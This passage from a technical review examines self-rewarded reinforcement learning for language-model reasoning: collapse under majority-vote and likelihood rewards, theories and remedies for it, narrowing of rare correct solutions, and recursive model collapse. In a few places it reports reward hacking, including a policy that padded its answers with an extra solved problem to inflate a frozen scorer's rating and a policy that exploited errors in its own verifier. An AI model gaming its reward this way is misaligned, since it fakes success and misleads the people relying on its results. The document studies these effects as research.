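Intuitor's results on code are harder to explain by formatting alone. After training on mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%. When the training reward came from majority voting or true answers instead, accuracy fell to about 8.5%. Zhao, Kang and colleagues found that Intuitor made the model write longer solutions and reason in words before writing code. This may not be new knowledge either, but it is a useful change in behavior that rewarding the final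 answer didn't produce.

In another result, self-training beat the model's existing vote. He and colleagues applied majority-vote training to Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The trained model averaged 68.1% on single attempts, while a vote among 1,024 samples from the untrained model was right 50.8% of the time, a difference of about five problems. If training had only strengthened the majority answer to each problem separately, accuracy could not have risen much above the original vote, so training on some problems must have changed the answers to others. This doesn't show that the model found solutions it could never have sampled before, because the comparison was with the untrained model's vote, not its coverage.

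### Gains followed by decline

He and colleagues published a much longer and more systematic test in March 2026. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction training, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. By default, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems per training step, and the training used no KL penalty. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 using 32 solutions per problem.

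At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on true answers. Later, accuracy fell while the model's self-assigned reward, the share of samples that agreed with the vote, kept rising. He et al. call this collapse. Entropy also fell faster than it did with true answers.

They then varied four settings for each of the five rewards to see whether poor tuning was to blame. For majority voting, taking more samples per problem unexpectedly made training less stable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for the whole pass through the data with eight or fewer. More samples give a more accurate estimate of the majority answer, so noisy votes can't be the main cause of the collapse. Reusing old samples made training collapse even sooner, within 20 steps when each batch was used for 64 small updates, one problem at a time.

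Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. He et al. take this as evidence of a basic limit rather than an engineering problem. The evidence is good for this model and dataset, but they tested one remedy too weakly to rule it out. Their KL penalty, with a strength of β = 0.005, delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. A penalty that weak hardly constrains the model, because under the formula for the best policy, a reward of 1 multiplies an output's relative probability by e^200. A strength of 0.5 or 1 would have tested whether holding the model near its starting point can prevent the collapse.

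How soon a model collapsed depended strongly on which model it was. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on long reasoning remained stable throughout. Larger models did not last longer; Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed sooner than the 1.7B version.

He and colleagues suggest using the time to collapse to choose models for later training on true answers. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under self-reward also gained more from true answers, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. They say the test requires no labels, but they define collapse as the step at which fewer than 1% of the self-assigned rewards agree with the true ones, and checking that takes labels. Collapse in this sense is an extreme failure. A wrong sample that loses the vote gets a reward of 0 under both schemes,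 so agreement below 1% means that almost every sample gives the winning answer and that this answer is wrong.

### How each formula leads to its own failure

Rewarding path probability produced very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below one. At a probability of 0.9 per token, an output 20 tokens shorter than another is about eight times as probable. GRPO strengthens this effect. If one solution in a group of eight is far more probable than the rest, it receives a score of about 2.5 and each of the others about −0.4, so a single update pushes the model strongly toward the shortest solution and away from the other seven.

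The rewards based on average log-probability and on token entropy both produced repetitive text. Averaging removes the advantage of short outputs, but predictable text then raises the score, as the filler tokens did in the four-token example, and repeated text is especially predictable. A correct but unusual step lowers the score, because the model is typically uncertain around it.

Majority voting declined more slowly. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gains nothing directly by shortening or padding its reasoning. Self-certainty also declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Of the five, it was the least sensitive to the settings, but its gains were limited.

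Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so a model can raise it by padding its answers with text that is easy to predict. Zhao, Kang and colleagues saw this when they scored outputs with a frozen copy of the original model. After about 100 updates, the policy had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the average while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current policy scored its own outputs.

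This result need not conflict with the mathematical analysis, in which a fixed reward sharpened less than one that follows the policy, because the two concern different failures. The analysis compares how far the probabilities move among a fixed list of paths, whereas here the policy found a new kind of output that the frozen scorer rated too highly. It isn't clear why the policy didn't exploit the updated scorer in the same way. The updated scorer's success doesn't establish that it is safe over longer training, since the main Intuitor runs were much shorter than the 1,000 steps at which He and colleagues saw their most stable run fail.

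### Training on one problem at a time

To see what happens to individual answers, He and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each of 25 problems from MATH-500. Each copy trained for 100 rounds with average log-probability as the reward. They checked whether greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, gave the right answer before and after training.

Training changed the correctness of the greedy answer in only 3 of the 25 cases. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it started with, whether or not it was correct.

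The outcome depended on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. In the two cases that improved, that sample was usually correct, even though greedy decoding at first gave a wrong answer. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete path, as in the six-path example.

He and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model on six problems where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, using one problem per copy, and tested each copy on two problems it had not seen. The copies became more confident in their mistakes on the training problems, but surprisingly, their answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right.

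The two test problems were the two that had improved in the earlier experiment, so He and colleagues already knew that sharpening would help on them. The result shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another, and that its effect on the second doesn't depend on whether the first answer was right. It doesn't show how often the spread helps, which would take a random sample of test problems.

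A larger version gives somewhat better evidence. He et al. selected 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong but had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, every label the model had used was wrong, yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose and it did not collapse. Since the labels were all wrong, the gain must have come from something more general, such as greater consistency or better formatting. Benchmark gains are therefore weak evidence that a self-assigned reward identifies correct reasoning.

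### Why more problems make collapse more likely

He and colleagues next varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 while keeping the number of updates at 600. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but accuracy declined with 512 or more. Three random selections of problems at each of the three smallest sizes gave the same result. Each problem appeared 600 times in the set of 32 but only about 38 times in the set of 512, so repetition alone doesn't cause collapse.

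They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model only locally. After 600 training steps, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This describes the difference but doesn't explain why a wide mixture of problems would pull the model toward wrong answers.

Theories that treat each problem separately don't explain it either. They predict that the model will keep its initial majority answer to every problem, including where that answer is correct. He et al. tested an extreme case in which they updated the model 1,024 times using votes from a single round. Agreement with those votes reached 100%, but accuracy on all three contests fell to zero. They present this as confirmation of their theory. The result confirms that the reward can reach its maximum, but the loss of all accuracy must involve interactions between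 problems.

Ding proposed an explanation in October 2026. All problems share the network's parameters, and some changes to these parameters push every answer in the same direction. In Ding's simplest model, each of N problems has two possible answers, which we can call plus and minus. The log-odds of "plus" on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i affects only that problem, v affects all of them, and λ sets the strength of the shared effect. Each update averages over the problems. A problem's own parameter therefore receives only 1/N of the training signal, while the shared parameter receives a contribution from every problem.

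If half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, their contributions to v cancel. For example, if the probability of plus is 0.60 in one group and 0.40 in the other, majority voting with three votes per problem pushes them with strengths of +0.048 and −0.048. If sampling noise then shifts every problem slightly toward plus, to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become +0.068 and −0.025. They no longer cancel, and the net push moves v further toward plus.

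This feedback operates only while the model is uncertain. When the probabilities lie between about 0.21 and 0.79, a shared shift grows. Outside that range it shrinks. Collapse is therefore a race. Each problem becomes confident in its own answer at a speed proportional to 1/N, while the shared shift grows at a speed that doesn't depend on N. With more problems, the model stays uncertain for longer and the shared shift has more time to take over. Ding's formula for the critical number of problems is

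N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)]).

Here δ is the size of the initial accidental shift, a is the size of the starting log-odds, F(a) is the push at that starting point, and F* is the largest possible push, about 0.096. As the starting probability approaches 0.79, the edge of the uncertain range, F(a) approaches F* and the critical number grows without limit. Doubling λ divides the critical number by four.

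In simulations, Ding found that a numerator of about 2.6 fits a wide range of cases. With λ = 0.1 and a starting probability of 0.62 for each problem's preferred answer, the formula gives about 510 problems, and the simulations gave 536. With a starting probability of 0.75, the formula gives about 10,000, and the simulations gave 8,740. In runs that collapsed, the self-assigned reward rose to 99.9% while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer.

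The figure of 536 is close to the size at which He and colleagues saw collapse. This is not evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ = 0.1 for the simulations and did not measure it in a language model, and a different value would give a different threshold.

### A test in a small Transformer

Ding then tested the idea in a small Transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models. The network was given six digits and had to classify whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained it briefly with labels, reaching 82% to 92% accuracy, and then continued training with majority-vote rewards alone.

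Ding removed the shared push from one version of the network by having it process each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtract the second output from the first. The subtraction cancels any change that raises all outputs equally. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared term back, it collapsed in 335 of 336. This is strong evidence that the shared push causes this kind of collapse in this network, because Ding removed and restored it while leaving the rest of the network the same.

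An ordinary version also reproduced the effect of dataset size. At the lowest sampling temperature, one network did not collapse in any of six runs with 16 problems, but collapsed in all six with 512 or more. Higher temperatures, which make the model less certain, increased the number of collapses.

The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Ding's best predictor, which used measurements taken before training, was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictor ranked the runs by risk fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.87, but it underestimated the risk of collapse. For one network it implied almost no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of that network's 42 runs collapsed. Part of the reason is that training changes how strongly the problems affect one another, while the theory treats these effects as fixed.

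In Ding's account, sharpening on one problem can also make the model more confident in its own separate answer to another, so the second problem leaves the uncertain range sooner. When this effect is strong enough, adding problems no longer causes collapse in the simplified model. This fits He and colleagues' finding that sharpening can spread between problems without forcing them all to the same answer. The theory is a plausible explanation for the effect of dataset size in He and colleagues' experiments, but Ding did not test it on a pretrained language model. A direct test would be to measure how much sharpening on one problem raises confidence on others in the model used in those experiments.

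### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training on a small set at test time has the best support among methods that keep the self-assigned reward. He et al. trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 without using their answers, and accuracy rose and then held steady on those problems and on AIME 2024. When they used the same reward on the full collection of 17,000 problems, accuracy declined as usual. In the experiment with 32 wrong majority answers, average accuracy elsewhere rose, but the model became certain of its mistakes on the training problems, so a person who wants answers to those particular problems would be worse off.

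Stopping early also avoids the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, performance peaked after about ten steps of entropy minimization, while He and colleagues' majority-vote training could continue for hundreds. A few labeled problems would be enough to detect when accuracy starts to fall, but the method would then need some labels.

Yu and colleagues' RESTRAIN changes the reward by giving some weight to answers that lose the vote and penalizing solutions to problems on which the samples agree too little. Yu and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of training on true answers. Their measurements before training showed that low agreement is a sensible warning sign in mathematics, but the penalty doesn't address confident errors. If a wrong answer has 60% of the votes and the only correct path has 40%, agreement is fairly high and the wrong answer still gets more weight. On problems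 with low agreement, penalizing every solution also lowers the probability of any correct ones.

Ding tested a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across problems. In the simplified model, it prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, a large enough bonus stopped the network, in all 24 runs, from giving every problem the same answer, but accuracy still fell to about chance. The network had learned a balanced rule unrelated to the task, so a developer who monitored only the variety of answers would have missed the failure.

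Self-verification rewards a model based on its own check of an answer's content instead of its confidence. He and colleagues tried it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a correct expression takes a search, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. The model wrote expressions and then judged, in a separate prompt, whether each met the rules, and this judgment was used as the reward.

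Self-verification beat the average log-probability reward for both the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter base models. Around step 200, the policy began to exploit errors in the model's checking, and agreement between its verdicts and the true results fell. Agreement then recovered to above 50%, and accuracy continued to rise. An instruction-trained version started above 60% accuracy and rose past 80%. This version worked with both checking prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the base model worked with only one.

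An unusual but correct expression can earn the full reward under this scheme, because the check depends on the numbers, not on how familiar the expression looks. This is an important advantage over rewarding confidence. But Countdown answers are especially easy to check, since a short program could do it perfectly. The experiment doesn't show that a model can check a long proof well enough to train on its own verdicts, and a model may well reject an argument that is unfamiliar to it.

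### What the studies measured

None of these studies followed correct but unusual reasoning paths through training. The table lists what they measured instead.

| Study | Main measurements during or after training |
|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (RLSC) | Accuracy |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues (RENT) | Accuracy and confidence |
| Zhao, Kang and colleagues (Intuitor) | Accuracy, response length and self-certainty |
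| Gao and colleagues (one problem) | Accuracy and the shape of the distribution of token scores |
| He and colleagues | Accuracy, entropy, response length and distance from the original model |
| Ding | Accuracy and agreement of final answers across problems |

Severe collapse must include narrowing in the strict sense. When accuracy falls to zero on problems the model could sometimes solve, the correct paths have lost probability, including the unusual ones. It is uncertain whether narrowing also occurs in the early stage, because accuracy can rise whether unusual correct paths survive or a more common correct path replaces them.

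Gao and colleagues' tests at different sampling temperatures provide limited evidence about that stage. After entropy minimization, accuracy fell steadily as the temperature rose, while models trained on true answers often did better at higher temperatures. Sampling at a higher temperature draws more tokens to which the model gives lower probabilities, so entropy minimization may have left fewer useful alternatives among them. But it also draws more wrong tokens, and average accuracy can't separate the two effects. A direct test would collect correct solutions that the model rarely writes and measure their probabilities before training, at peak accuracy and after the decline.

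## How much narrowing remains when only correct answers are rewarded

Ordinary reinforcement learning also narrows a model, so self-likelihood weighting should be judged by how much further it narrows the model. A reward for correct answers does not depend on likelihood, but the model still samples likely solutions more often.

### Why likely solutions gain on rare ones

Suppose a model solves a problem by a common correct path with probability 0.30 and by a rare correct path with probability 0.01, and answers wrongly with probability 0.69. In a group of 16 samples, the common path appears at least once 99.7% of the time, and the rare path about 15% of the time.

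Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove two results about rewarding only correct answers. In their model, a checker gives a reward of 1 to each correct solution in a sample from the original policy, and training then finds the best policy under a KL penalty. The first result, selection bias, is that a common correct path is more likely to gain probability than a rare one, because training treats a correct path that is missing from the sample as if it were wrong. In the example, with a penalty weight of β = 1, if the sample lacks the rare path, the common path rises from 0.30 to about 0.54 and the rare path falls from 0.01 to 0.0066. If the sample includes the rare path, it rises to 0.018. The rare path is missing 85% of the time, so its average probability after one round falls to about 0.008. This means that even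 a perfectly accurate reward can cause narrowing in the strict sense.

The second result, reinforcement bias, is that if the sample contains every correct path, each path's gain is proportional to its original probability. The common path gains 0.23 and the rare one gains 0.008. Both grow by the same factor of 1.77, so the common path is still 30 times as likely as the rare one, and the gains don't narrow the distribution among correct paths.

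Gradient steps do increase that ratio, as they did in Mei and colleagues' setting. The table shows the same example under exact gradient steps with no penalty, with all the wrong answers combined into one option.

| Accuracy | Common correct path | Rare correct path |
|---|---|---|
| 31% (start) | 30% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 49% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 89% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 98.8% | 0.2% |

The rare path gains a little probability at first, while the wrong answers lose it. The rare path falls below its starting point only later, as the common path becomes dominant. In this example, stopping at 50% accuracy would avoid this decline but give up most of the improvement in accuracy.

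### A direct measurement on formal proofs

In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) rewarded a model for correctness and followed individual correct solutions through training, which none of the studies of confidence rewards did. The model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a lucky final answer gets no reward. It attempted each of 9,600 theorems 32 times.

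For the first 800 training problems, one study ranked the correct proofs by their probability under the original model and checked which had become more probable after GRPO. Training often raised the probability of the likeliest proofs and almost never that of the least likely ones. This is good evidence of narrowing in the strict sense, because it compares each proof's probability before and after training. However, the comparison tracks exact texts, so a rare proof could become less probable while a slightly reworded version becomes more probable.

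On 200 theorems kept out of training, GRPO clearly improved the success rate when the model had 1 to 16 attempts at each theorem. The advantage shrank with more attempts, and with several hundred, the original model solved more theorems.

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives a correct proof

1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G,

where G is the number of attempts and rank 0 is the most probable attempt. With 32 attempts, the most probable proof earns 0.75 if it is correct and the least probable earns 0.99. Wrong proofs still earn 0.

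The effect can be stronger than it appears from these numbers, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If 31 of 32 attempts are correct, the average reward is about 0.84, so roughly 12 correct proofs have rewards below that and training makes them less probable. This could explain why the method slightly reduced success with one or two attempts while clearly improving it with many.

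During one pass through the training problems, the original model solved 7,707 of them, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the best version with the unlikeliness reward solved 8,065. That version also had a stronger KL penalty and used each batch of samples twice. With those two changes alone, GRPO solved 8,008. GRPO stops raising a sample's probability once it has grown by a set ratio, so likely proofs reach the limit first and the second use of the batch mostly helps rarer ones. The stronger penalty alone prevented the decline in success when many attempts were allowed, but brought little improvement.

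In a larger run, pass@128 on the held-out theorems rose from 83.1% to 88.8%. On miniF2F, a standard set of formal problems, it rose only from 49.2% to 50.6%.

Gai and colleagues found that the unlikeliness reward did less well on ordinary mathematics problems. Their own method, differential smoothing, gives extra credit to unlikely correct solutions and an extra penalty to unlikely wrong ones. One of their comparisons extends to 8,192 attempts per problem. The table shows the difference in pass@k from the original model, in percentage points.

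| Attempts (k) | Ordinary GRPO | Differential smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 3,072 | −1.4 | +2.7 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Ordinary GRPO solved more problems than the original model at up to 2,048 attempts per problem. The coverage it lost was therefore mostly on problems that the original model solved less than once in a thousand attempts.

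The loss can appear much sooner in other settings. In *All Roads Lead to Rome*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared models that reason about images with the base models they came from. The trained models were more accurate on one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given four. They also ran GRPO themselves and measured how much the reasoning differed across ten responses to the same question. This diversity dropped sharply in the first 20 steps, when the model had seen very little of the training data.

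### Which updates reduce entropy

GRPO gives each sample a score, usually called its advantage, which can be positive or negative. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested which samples cause the loss of entropy by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with either only positive-advantage samples or only negative-advantage ones. The table gives averages (%) over five mathematics benchmarks and over two others, one for programming and one for following instructions.

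| Training | Final entropy | Mathematics, one attempt | Mathematics, pass@64 | Other tasks, one attempt | Other tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | 20.40 | 68.35 | 13.15 | 55.30 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 44.99 | 71.26 | 21.10 | 52.47 |
| Without negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.30 | 67.65 | 19.55 | 52.52 |
| Without positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.70 | 73.49 | 18.67 | 44.29 |
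| GRPO with entropy kept near its starting level | 0.309 | 45.35 | 73.75 | 17.98 | 51.07 |

Positive advantages drove the loss of entropy because they raise the probability of sampled tokens, which lowers the probability of every alternative. The sampled tokens are mostly ones the model already favors. Lowering the probability of a token sampled in a wrong answer shifts some of its probability to the alternatives.

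Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, show that the effect of a reward on entropy also depends on the rewarded token's probability. By their approximation, rewarding a token lowers the entropy at its position if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy there, and raises it if the probability is below. At the fourth token of the example at the start, suppose the wrong continuation has probability 0.8, the correct one has 0.1, and a third token has the remaining 0.1. The entropy is 0.64, so the threshold is about 0.53. Rewarding the correct continuation raises entropy, and so does penalizing the wrong one. A reward for correct answers therefore broadens the distribution where the model is confidently wrong, provided that the model samples the correct token at all, whereas a reward for confidence narrows it.

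Evidence is mixed on whether penalizing only wrong answers avoids narrowing. *CoRPO* (2025) cites an experiment in which this training improved pass@k across the whole range of k. Jin and colleagues' mathematics results are compatible with that, but on their other tasks the same training gave the lowest pass@64.

Their table also shows that a model can lose much of its entropy without losing coverage. Ordinary GRPO reduced entropy almost to zero, yet pass@64 in mathematics rose by three points. Coverage fell most clearly in instruction following, which was not part of the training. Accuracy on one attempt rose there from 22.67% to 29.83%, but pass@64 fell from 80.46% to 70.38%.

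The improvement didn't require a loss of entropy either. Jin and colleagues added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell too low, which kept it near its starting level, and mathematics accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary GRPO.

Jin and colleagues found that pass@64 in mathematics fell from 74.39% with one update per batch to 71.26% with four. He, Fried and Welleck found that more updates helped, but they reused the same samples, which reinforced the rarer ones again. Jin and colleagues split each batch into parts and used each sample only once.

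Before training, correct responses had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. After GRPO, both kinds were more probable and the gap was narrower. Across four runs with different entropy settings, the runs that lost more entropy also had worse calibration. A confidence reward applied after such training would therefore be a weaker signal of correctness, even though the earlier reward was accurate.

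### Correct examples that hide a choice

Coverage can also fall in supervised fine-tuning, so some narrowing comes from the training examples. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, attribute the loss partly to "forks in the road", points where several continuations look reasonable and the example follows one without explaining why.

The puzzles used to test the idea have a chain of equations that splits into two branches at the start, and only one branch leads to the variable in question. Solving forward requires choosing a branch first, while working back from that variable avoids the choice.

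With forward examples, pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The model became confident at the fork even when it chose the wrong branch. With reverse examples, pass@k stayed nearly perfect at every k. In a control, Nguyen and colleagues kept the forward order but added a line explaining the choice of branch. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters then reached 93% pass@1 and 100% pass@32, with no later decline. So the unexplained choice of branch caused the earlier drop in pass@k at larger k, not the direction of the solution.

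The same contrast appeared under GRPO, where coverage fell for the model that had learned forward solutions but not for the one that had learned reverse solutions. Rewarding correct answers caused narrowing here only when the model had to choose between paths without having learned to tell which was right.

They next trained models on grade-school word problems, with half of the solutions in ordinary language and half in Python. In one version, each problem had a solution in only one style. In the other, each problem appeared with both. Although the overall mixture was the same, pass@k at large k eventually fell sharply in the first version and only slightly in the second. With one style per problem, the model learned to commit to a single style for each question. This suggests that adding unusual solutions to a dataset may do little for coverage unless the same problems also appear with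 their usual solutions.

Nguyen and colleagues recovered some of the lost coverage without more training. They made the model start each solution with one of its eight most likely first tokens, chosen at random. Late in training, this gave a higher pass@k than normal sampling. They conclude that the training had suppressed the alternative paths rather than erased them.

Sampling at a temperature of 1.3 may work about as well as choosing the first token, though. After eight passes through the data, the first-token method's pass@64 was 91% for one model and 79% for another, compared with 90% and 80% for temperature sampling. Both results support the view that the models can still produce some reasoning paths that seemed lost.

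### Correctness and likelihood as rewards in one experiment

The best evidence on how much a likelihood reward adds to narrowing comes from *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, which trained the same models with each reward separately. The likelihood reward was the original model's log-probability for the whole response. In the main runs, this reward eventually made responses very short and accuracy collapsed, so any narrowing among full solutions is hard to see.

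A second set of runs removed the advantage of short responses by calculating the likelihood over a fixed number of tokens. The table compares the final models from those runs with the originals. Each cell gives pass@1 followed by pass@16, both in percent.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Correctness reward | Likelihood reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 / 87.5 | 65.8 / 89.4 | 60.0 / 79.6 |
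| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 / 76.3 | 50.6 / 79.2 | 44.5 / 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0 / 47.8 | 26.7 / 46.2 | 24.6 / 43.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | 10.8 / 37.5 | 17.3 / 41.9 | 18.3 / 39.0 |

The likelihood reward raised pass@1 in all four cases but lowered pass@16 in three, while the correctness reward lowered pass@16 in only one. Pass@16 was 3 to 10 points lower with the likelihood reward than with the correctness reward. This gap is a reasonable first estimate of the extra narrowing the likelihood reward causes in these models, but the fixed-length comparison covers only two small models and one type of likelihood reward.

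The difference was much smaller early in training. In the original runs, where response length could vary, the best checkpoint for the likelihood reward had a pass@16 on MATH-500 of 88.9% for Qwen and 79.5% for Llama, both above the original models. A 4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern on harder contest problems. Its pass@16 on AIME 2025 rose from 40.0% before training to 53.3% at the best checkpoint with the likelihood reward and 48.9% at the best checkpoint with the correctness reward. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the difference between the two rewards is little more than one problem. Early stopping therefore seems to prevent most of the measurable loss at 16 attempts, though rarer solutions could still have become less likely.

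There is less evidence on how fast entropy falls. He, Zuo and colleagues saw it fall faster when they rewarded agreement with the majority vote than when they rewarded matching the true answer. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, the likelihood reward steadily reduced both entropy and response length, so the fall in entropy partly reflects a change in the kind of response. Jin and colleagues isolated the effect better by keeping the correctness reward and adding a small reward for low entropy. With this addition, the model lost more entropy and its calibration got worse.

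A strong preference for likely text can outweigh a reward for correct answers. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* rewarded correct answers while penalizing distance from a sharpened copy of the original model. The optimal policy under this objective is proportional to π^α × exp(reward/β), where π is the original probability. With β = 0.01, the Qwen model scored 64.0% on MATH-500 at α = 1 (no sharpening) and 19.4% at α = 4.

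A rough calculation shows how this can happen. At β = 0.01, a correct answer gains a factor of e^100. If each token has probability 0.9, a wrong response that is 300 tokens shorter than the correct one is more likely by a factor of about e^32. At α = 4 this factor becomes about e^126, which outweighs the e^100 from the reward. Reducing β to 0.0001 made the reward dominant again, and the score returned to 65.6%.

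### When the loss is worth accepting

Lower diversity can be worth accepting for higher reliability. Most people ask a question once and can't check the answer, so they benefit when the model reliably gives its best solution. A correct path with probability 0.01 is of little use to them, because they would rarely see it and couldn't tell it from the many wrong answers that are just as rare. Much of a model's original entropy also comes from wrong answers, and losing those is an improvement.

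Gai and colleagues found that the value of diversity depends on how many correct solutions a task has. They added an entropy bonus to GRPO and measured the change in pass@8. The bonus lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which averaged 1.5 distinct correct solutions, and by 6.0% on mathematics problems, which averaged 3.7. It raised pass@8 by 1.0% and 3.4% on two versions of Countdown, which averaged 6.5 and 15.7 solutions. With only four tasks, the pattern is rough, but it explains why extra entropy can hurt even when the model has eight attempts.

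Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions because they depend on different problems. He, Fried and Welleck calculate what happens when training raises the chance of a correct solution by a fifth. If the chance was 1 in 2, pass@1 rises by 10 points and pass@512 hardly changes, because it was already almost 100%. If the chance was 1 in 512, pass@1 rises by only 0.04 points, but pass@512 rises from 63% to 70%. Training that helps on problems the model often solves and does harm on problems it rarely solves will therefore raise pass@1 and lower pass@512.

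Which measure matters depends mainly on whether someone can easily check the answers. A mathematician with a proof checker can run thousands of attempts and keep the only one that works, so a model that has lost a rare proof is less useful to them. The loss also matters to a developer who plans more reinforcement learning.

### What small models can't settle

These experiments mostly used models with at most 8 billion parameters, short solutions and rewards of 0 or 1. The Lean proofs had a limit of 512 tokens, and *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* trained with limits of 2,048 and 4,096. Setlur and Kumar argue that reinforcement learning may do little more than sharpen under conditions like these, with short token budgets, narrow training data and rewards only for the final outcome. A model with room to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again could reach a solution it would almost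 never write directly. These studies may therefore be a poor guide to how much narrowing occurs in much larger systems with longer training.

Current systems can reach unusual correct results. A counterexample found with the AI model Fable shows that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. The result does not show how Fable's training weighted likely and unlikely solutions. It also does not rule out narrowing, because a model could lose many rare solutions in training and still find this one.

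## Training successive models on model-written text

Developers often train new models on text that earlier models wrote, so content that one model stops producing may be missing from the next model's training data. Researchers call it model collapse when rare content disappears over successive generations and quality then declines. This differs from collapse within a single self-rewarded training run, where accuracy falls while the model's reward rises.

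### Losing an approach by chance

Suppose a model uses an approach to a problem 1% of the time, and a developer draws 100 of its solutions and trains the next model to match their frequencies. The chance that none of the 100 uses the approach is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If none does, the next model gives the approach probability zero, and no later model in the chain can recover it.

Nothing in this process favors common approaches. Averaged over many runs, the approach's probability stays at 1%, because it averages about 1.6% in the runs where it survives. But once its probability reaches zero in a run, it stays there, so losses accumulate.

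Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derived how fast this happens. If an item is expected to appear m times in the first sample, it survives k generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−m × g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g_k). In the example, m is 1, and the approach is gone in about 53% of runs after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. With 1,000 samples per generation, m is 10 and the loss after ten generations falls to about 18%. They conclude that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to its count in the original data. Common words therefore last a long time, while a rare approach tends to be lost sooner because it starts with few copies.

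### Adding a likelihood weight

Now suppose the developer weights each solution by the model's probability for its approach. This squares the probabilities and rescales them, as in the six-path example. The effect on the rare approach depends on the probabilities of the other approaches.

| Other approaches | Rare approach after weighting | Chance that 100 samples miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Any, with no weight | 1% | 37% |
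| One at 99% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Ten at 9.9% each | 0.1% | 90% |
| Ninety-nine at 1% each | 1% | 37% |

In the last row, the weight has no effect at first because all approaches are equally likely. But the first sample will contain some approaches several times and miss others, and the next round of weighting amplifies these chance differences.

Larger samples make it less likely that a rare approach disappears by chance, but they don't stop likelihood weighting from making it rarer. With unlimited samples, unweighted training would keep an approach that starts at 1% at that share indefinitely. If a single alternative made up the other 99%, weighting would reduce the approach to about one in 10,000 in the first generation and one in 100 million in the second.

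Developers apply such a weight whenever they generate training text at a low temperature. Marchi, Soatto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* that a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T. T = 0.5 would therefore have exactly the effect shown in the table if it were applied to whole approaches instead of single tokens.

### Replacing the original data or keeping it

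Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the experiment that made model collapse widely known, reported in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34 (lower means the model predicts the text better). The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the training set. These continuations became the training data for the next model, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole chain five times.

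When no original data was kept, the models still learned part of the task but lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the loss was minor. The comparison isn't clean, because the models trained for five passes through the data in the setup without original data and ten in the other.

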